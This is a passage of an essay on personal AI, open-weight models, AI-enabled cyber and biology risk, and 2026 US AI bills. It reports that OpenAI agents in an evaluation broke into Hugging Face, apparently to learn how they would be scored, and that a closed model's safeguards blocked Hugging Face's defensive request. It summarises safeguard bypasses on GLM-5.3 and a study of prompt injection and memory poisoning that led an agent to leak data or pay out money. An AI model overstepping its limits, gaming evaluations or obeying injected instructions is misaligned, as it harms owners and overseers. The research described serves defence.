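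Thinking Machines has since released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, and Inkling-Small, both in July 2026. In November, the company's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) announced a successor to Inkling-Small with 594 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the original. The new model was at first available only through Tinker, but the company planned to publish its weights a week later, once outside safety testing was complete. Until then, customers could adapt the model but couldn't move their version off Tinker.

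Thinking Machines makes these models for customers to adapt, and it mostly has organisations in mind. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), the company is betting that enterprises want AI they can customise. Thinking Machines argues that it has better incentives than its rivals because it gains when customers make the most of their differences, while a lab that sells everyone the same model gains by absorbing those differences.

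That is a fair argument about companies, but it does little for their employees. Drago promised that Workshop Labs would be unable to sell a worker's data to their boss. When the boss is the customer, the company may own both the data and the model, and so keep what the model learned from a designer's taste after the designer leaves. Thinking Machines says it wants AI to cultivate employees' knowledge, and cites Toyota's decision in 2014 to bring expert craftsmen back to automated production lines. Another employer with the same tools could cut staff instead.

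Drago had worried that a company's purpose could drift. Workshop Labs was a public benefit corporation with a legal duty to expand economic opportunity, but Drago also wanted technical guarantees so that customers wouldn't have to rely on the founders' good intentions. The move to Thinking Machines is a good argument for such guarantees, because a change of owner doesn't let anyone read encrypted data as long as the new owner keeps running the same program.

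Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in 2025, before it had a product, and Axios names Nvidia among the investors. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, reported talks in September about another $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. Nvidia also makes the protected chips that Silo relied on. A personal AI built this way would depend on Nvidia for its funding, its computing power and part of its privacy, although owning shares wouldn't by itself let Nvidia read customers' data.

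Workshop Labs is only one company, and its founders may have preferred to work with a larger team. Still, its experience suggests that a small company can protect users' data at little extra cost, and that access to competitive models and affordable training is harder to secure. Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* describes another such company, First Person Labs, which is seven months old and wants to go further than the memory features in ChatGPT and Claude Code. Unless it can afford to train its own base model, it will have to build on someone else's.

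## Is it safe to spread powerful AI this widely?

Criminals and terrorists can get an open-weight model on the same terms as a small company that uses it to build personal AI. Drago and Laine admit this, but they want to make the world harder to attack rather than restrict access to AI. They follow Buterin's idea of "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up the technologies that protect people. They want government programmes modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to produce Covid vaccines quickly.

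Drago and Laine propose layered defences. Companies that make DNA to order would screen every order to guard against engineered pandemics, and sellers of other risky materials would check who their customers were. Sewage monitoring would catch an outbreak early, and ultraviolet lamps in ventilation systems would slow its spread. When Drago and Laine wrote, DNA screening was voluntary and looked mostly for known pathogens, so they want AI to flag new ones as well. They also want AI to rewrite old programs and help prove mathematically that code does only what it should.

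Layers work best when they fail for different reasons. Three layers that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through one in a thousand if they failed independently, but if the same attacks get past all three, they are no better than one layer.

### Can the defences arrive first?

Computer security is the first real test. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. In August the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar abilities, so the defenders' head start lasted four or five months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards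 in 64% to 100% of their tests.

Fasano and colleagues published this through Anthropic, which competes with open models and has a reason to stress their dangers. But other measurements give similar timing. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, against 165 for Mythos Preview and 171 for the best closed models in October, and warn that some scores are based on only a few tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, in the summer, and in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

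Nobody will rewrite the world's old software in seven months. In October, researchers using AI found decade-old flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Lake (2026) reports in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that the US cybersecurity agency at first knew of no attacks using the flaws, but five days later listed them as under active attack. Drago and Laine had named old code run by organisations without much technical skill as perhaps the biggest technical risk, and PHP fits that description well.

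A published fix can help attackers because it shows them where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. For about $1,000 of computing per version, the model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six versions released between mid-September and late October. The researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on preparation, and spending a similar sum on Google's Chrome did not produce a working attack. They recommend keeping fixes private until they can be sent to users, which is much easier than rewriting a browser.

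Real attacks have become cheap too. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at about 100 companies, at a cost of roughly $50 each. The hacker used Anthropic's Claude Code as well as models from DeepSeek, which releases its weights, so a ban on open weights would have removed only some of the tools.

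So far the damage has been far less severe than the disaster some people predicted. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had been released with open weights in April. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by that view after October's attacks, though nervously, and he expects an expensive change in how the industry handles software. The defences came late but have worked well enough to prevent the kind of catastrophe that Drago and Laine think would bring a lockdown.

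The risk in biology is harder to judge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

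With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. The group with AI got further at almost every intermediate step, and Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also tested beginners using models from the summer of 2025, so it doesn't show what a trained biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

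It does support Drago and Laine's expectation that physical materials and laboratory skill would remain obstacles. Screening DNA orders is therefore a well-chosen defence, because an attacker who has downloaded a model still has to buy the materials. Air disinfection will take longer, since someone has to install it building by building.

### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic now restricts access to dangerous abilities and sells the rest to everyone. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two products, released that November, with the same underlying model. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.

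The safeguards on an earlier pair of models, released in June, sent questions on some topics to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the requests were harmless. This is a minor limitation for most of what a personal AI would do. A shopkeeper's agent can order stock and chase late payers without knowing how to break into a server. Limits on a few dangerous subjects therefore don't create the monopoly over production that Drago and Laine fear. But Anthropic still decides who qualifies for the full model, and a self-employed security tester may not qualify.

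Open weights rule out this compromise. The freedom to modify a model also lets an attacker remove its safeguards, and AISI points out that nobody can recall the copies once they are released. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that governments may need to restrict open models for this reason. Giving people a personal AI that no company can switch off therefore means giving up a company's ability to police how the model is used.

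### An agent that takes orders from strangers

Personal AI also puts its owner at risk. An agent that reads its owner's mail also reads messages from strangers, and language models can't reliably distinguish information from commands. A message might contain hidden text instructing the agent to forward bank statements. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the agent has legitimate access to the data the attacker wants.

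OpenClaw, the most widely used personal agent in early 2026, runs on its owner's computer and relies on a model such as Claude or Gemini for its reasoning. It saves what it learns about its owner in files it rereads at the start of each session. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) connected OpenClaw to real email, payment and file systems and tried to make it take harmful actions without asking first, such as leaking private data or paying out money. They succeeded 24.6% of the time on average across four leading models. When they first tampered with its saved memories, its description of its role or its add-on programs, the rate rose to between 64% and 74%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, the rate rose from 10% to between 33% and 55%.

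Wang and colleagues planted most of the false entries by messaging the agent directly, so the figures show what happens once an attacker has access to the agent, not how often a stranger's email would provide that access. The agents saved 87% of the false entries on average. Telling them to wait for the owner's approval before changing these files cut that to 5%, but they then also rejected at least 87% of legitimate updates.

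That result is a problem for user alignment, which depends on an agent that keeps learning about its owner. Workshop Labs' product was meant to take in new emails continually, and some would come from people with bad intentions. An owner can delete a false line from a memory file, but if the agent has trained on it, the owner would probably have to find the line and retrain the agent.

Agents that ask before every payment would be safer, and Wang and colleagues counted any request for confirmation as a successful defence. But these agents would also be slower, and their owners would need to read the requests. Owners could also face legal risk. Joseph Steinberg, a security consultant whom Lake interviewed, wants the owners of an AI that hacks to face criminal charges. He had AI companies in mind, but under the same rule a designer might have to answer for what their hijacked agent did overnight.

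### Would wide diffusion stop a rogue AI?

One argument against spreading powerful AI is that a single developer without rivals could take its time over safety, while many developers in a race have many chances to make a fatal mistake. Drago and Laine reply that spreading AI would make it harder for a rogue AI to take over, because it would have to overcome everyone else, and they would have capable AI too.

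An attack in July 2026 gives them some support. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Forlini reports that Hugging Face first tried to get help from a closed model, whose safeguards blocked the request, and then used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 to help fend off the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 agents had joined in, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them. That is far from an attempt to seize power, but the agents came from one of the largest closed developers, so limiting AI to a few developers wouldn't have prevented the attack.

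Drago and Laine acknowledge that their argument assumes AI won't improve itself extremely fast. A rough calculation shows why this assumption matters. If the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, a defender whose model is six and a half months behind can handle tasks about 29% as long as the attacker's. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to one month and the lag stayed the same, the figure would be about 1%, and even millions of personal AIs might be no obstacle to attackers.

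Epoch AI's tests of whether AI can do Epoch's own research suggest that AI couldn't yet fully automate research by October. Mantell and Stewart report that six leading models attempted 11 realistic tasks and that none reliably met Epoch's standards. The models were weak at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, which an AI would need to do to improve itself without help. But the tests cover only one autumn's models, and they give little evidence of how quickly AI would improve once it could do this work.

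Greenblatt, who is more worried about fast progress, thinks that forcing companies to release the weights of very capable models would be dangerous, partly because it would speed up progress even more. But a central developer would also be hardest to restrain when AI is improving itself quickly, because nobody outside would have AI that could check its work. The case for centralising therefore depends on a developer that is careful with its AI and can also be trusted with the power it would gain.

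### Warning shots and the bills of 2026

Drago and Laine expect a "warning shot", a serious AI incident short of total catastrophe, to bring centralisation, though the response would depend on the kind of incident. They expect a malfunction or small-scale misuse to change little, and an attack from a rival country to make governments speed up their own AI. They expect a lockdown only if someone uses AI to cause a major catastrophe, or if a rogue AI attempts one that would kill huge numbers of people, even if the attempt is caught in time.

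The incidents of 2026 were at the small end of that scale. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (November 2026), but nobody died and the agents weren't trying to kill anyone. By Drago and Laine's account, Congress should have done little in response. Yet by early December its members had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

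The proposals differ in strength. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Separately, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, as Reason reports in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

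None of these is law, and the incidents may not be the main reason for them. Still, politicians have moved further after small incidents than Drago and Laine predicted, and in a different direction. The three regulatory proposals would supervise several private developers instead of merging them into one national project. Such supervision could still hurt diffusion, because a regulator that must approve each release would have good reason to be strictest with open weights, which can't be recalled once released. The prediction about a major catastrophe remains untested.

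### Fine-tuning without the weights

Greenblatt proposes a middle way, mandatory interoperability, which Laine called a great idea. AI companies would keep their weights secret but would have to let outsiders adapt their models and align them differently. *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* calls for much deeper access than prompts allow, including the freedom to retrain all of a model's weights and choose what the training rewards. Competing firms could then offer versions of the same model, and users could pick the one most loyal to them. Greenblatt compares this to rules that make telecoms companies open their networks to rivals.

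Spreading powerful AI this widely would need a separate layer to prevent misuse, because fine-tuning can remove a model's own safeguards. Fable's filter, which passes dangerous questions to a weaker model, shows roughly how this might work, and a similar filter could sit in front of any customer's version. But the filter has to read the questions, so it would be hard to keep the AI private unless the filter runs inside the same protected hardware as the model. Someone also has to check the fine-tuning, or customers could train their models to get around the filter.

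Greenblatt acknowledges that a company could use safety rules to control its customers. Under the proposal, companies would comply with a common misuse standard and sell access like a commodity, under terms of service that give them little power. At a minimum, they would have to publish their rules for banning users. A regulator like the one now proposed in Congress could enforce this, for example by approving a powerful model only if its developer let outsiders fine-tune it.

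One commenter objected that AI companies' power comes from their profits and from having better models than the public, and that fine-tuning access removes neither. Another replied that competition among the firms doing the fine-tuning could take some of the profit. More frequent releases, which Greenblatt also wants, would narrow the gap between public and internal models. But the developer would still decide what to build next. It could also charge more or retire the model that a user's personal version depends on, unless the law also controlled prices and withdrawals.

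In a stronger form of the proposal, companies would give their model weights to several secure third parties, which would run the fine-tuning services. A user who had a dispute with one host could then move to another without losing access to the model. But each extra host would give thieves another place to steal the weights from, and a single theft could make a closed model openly available.
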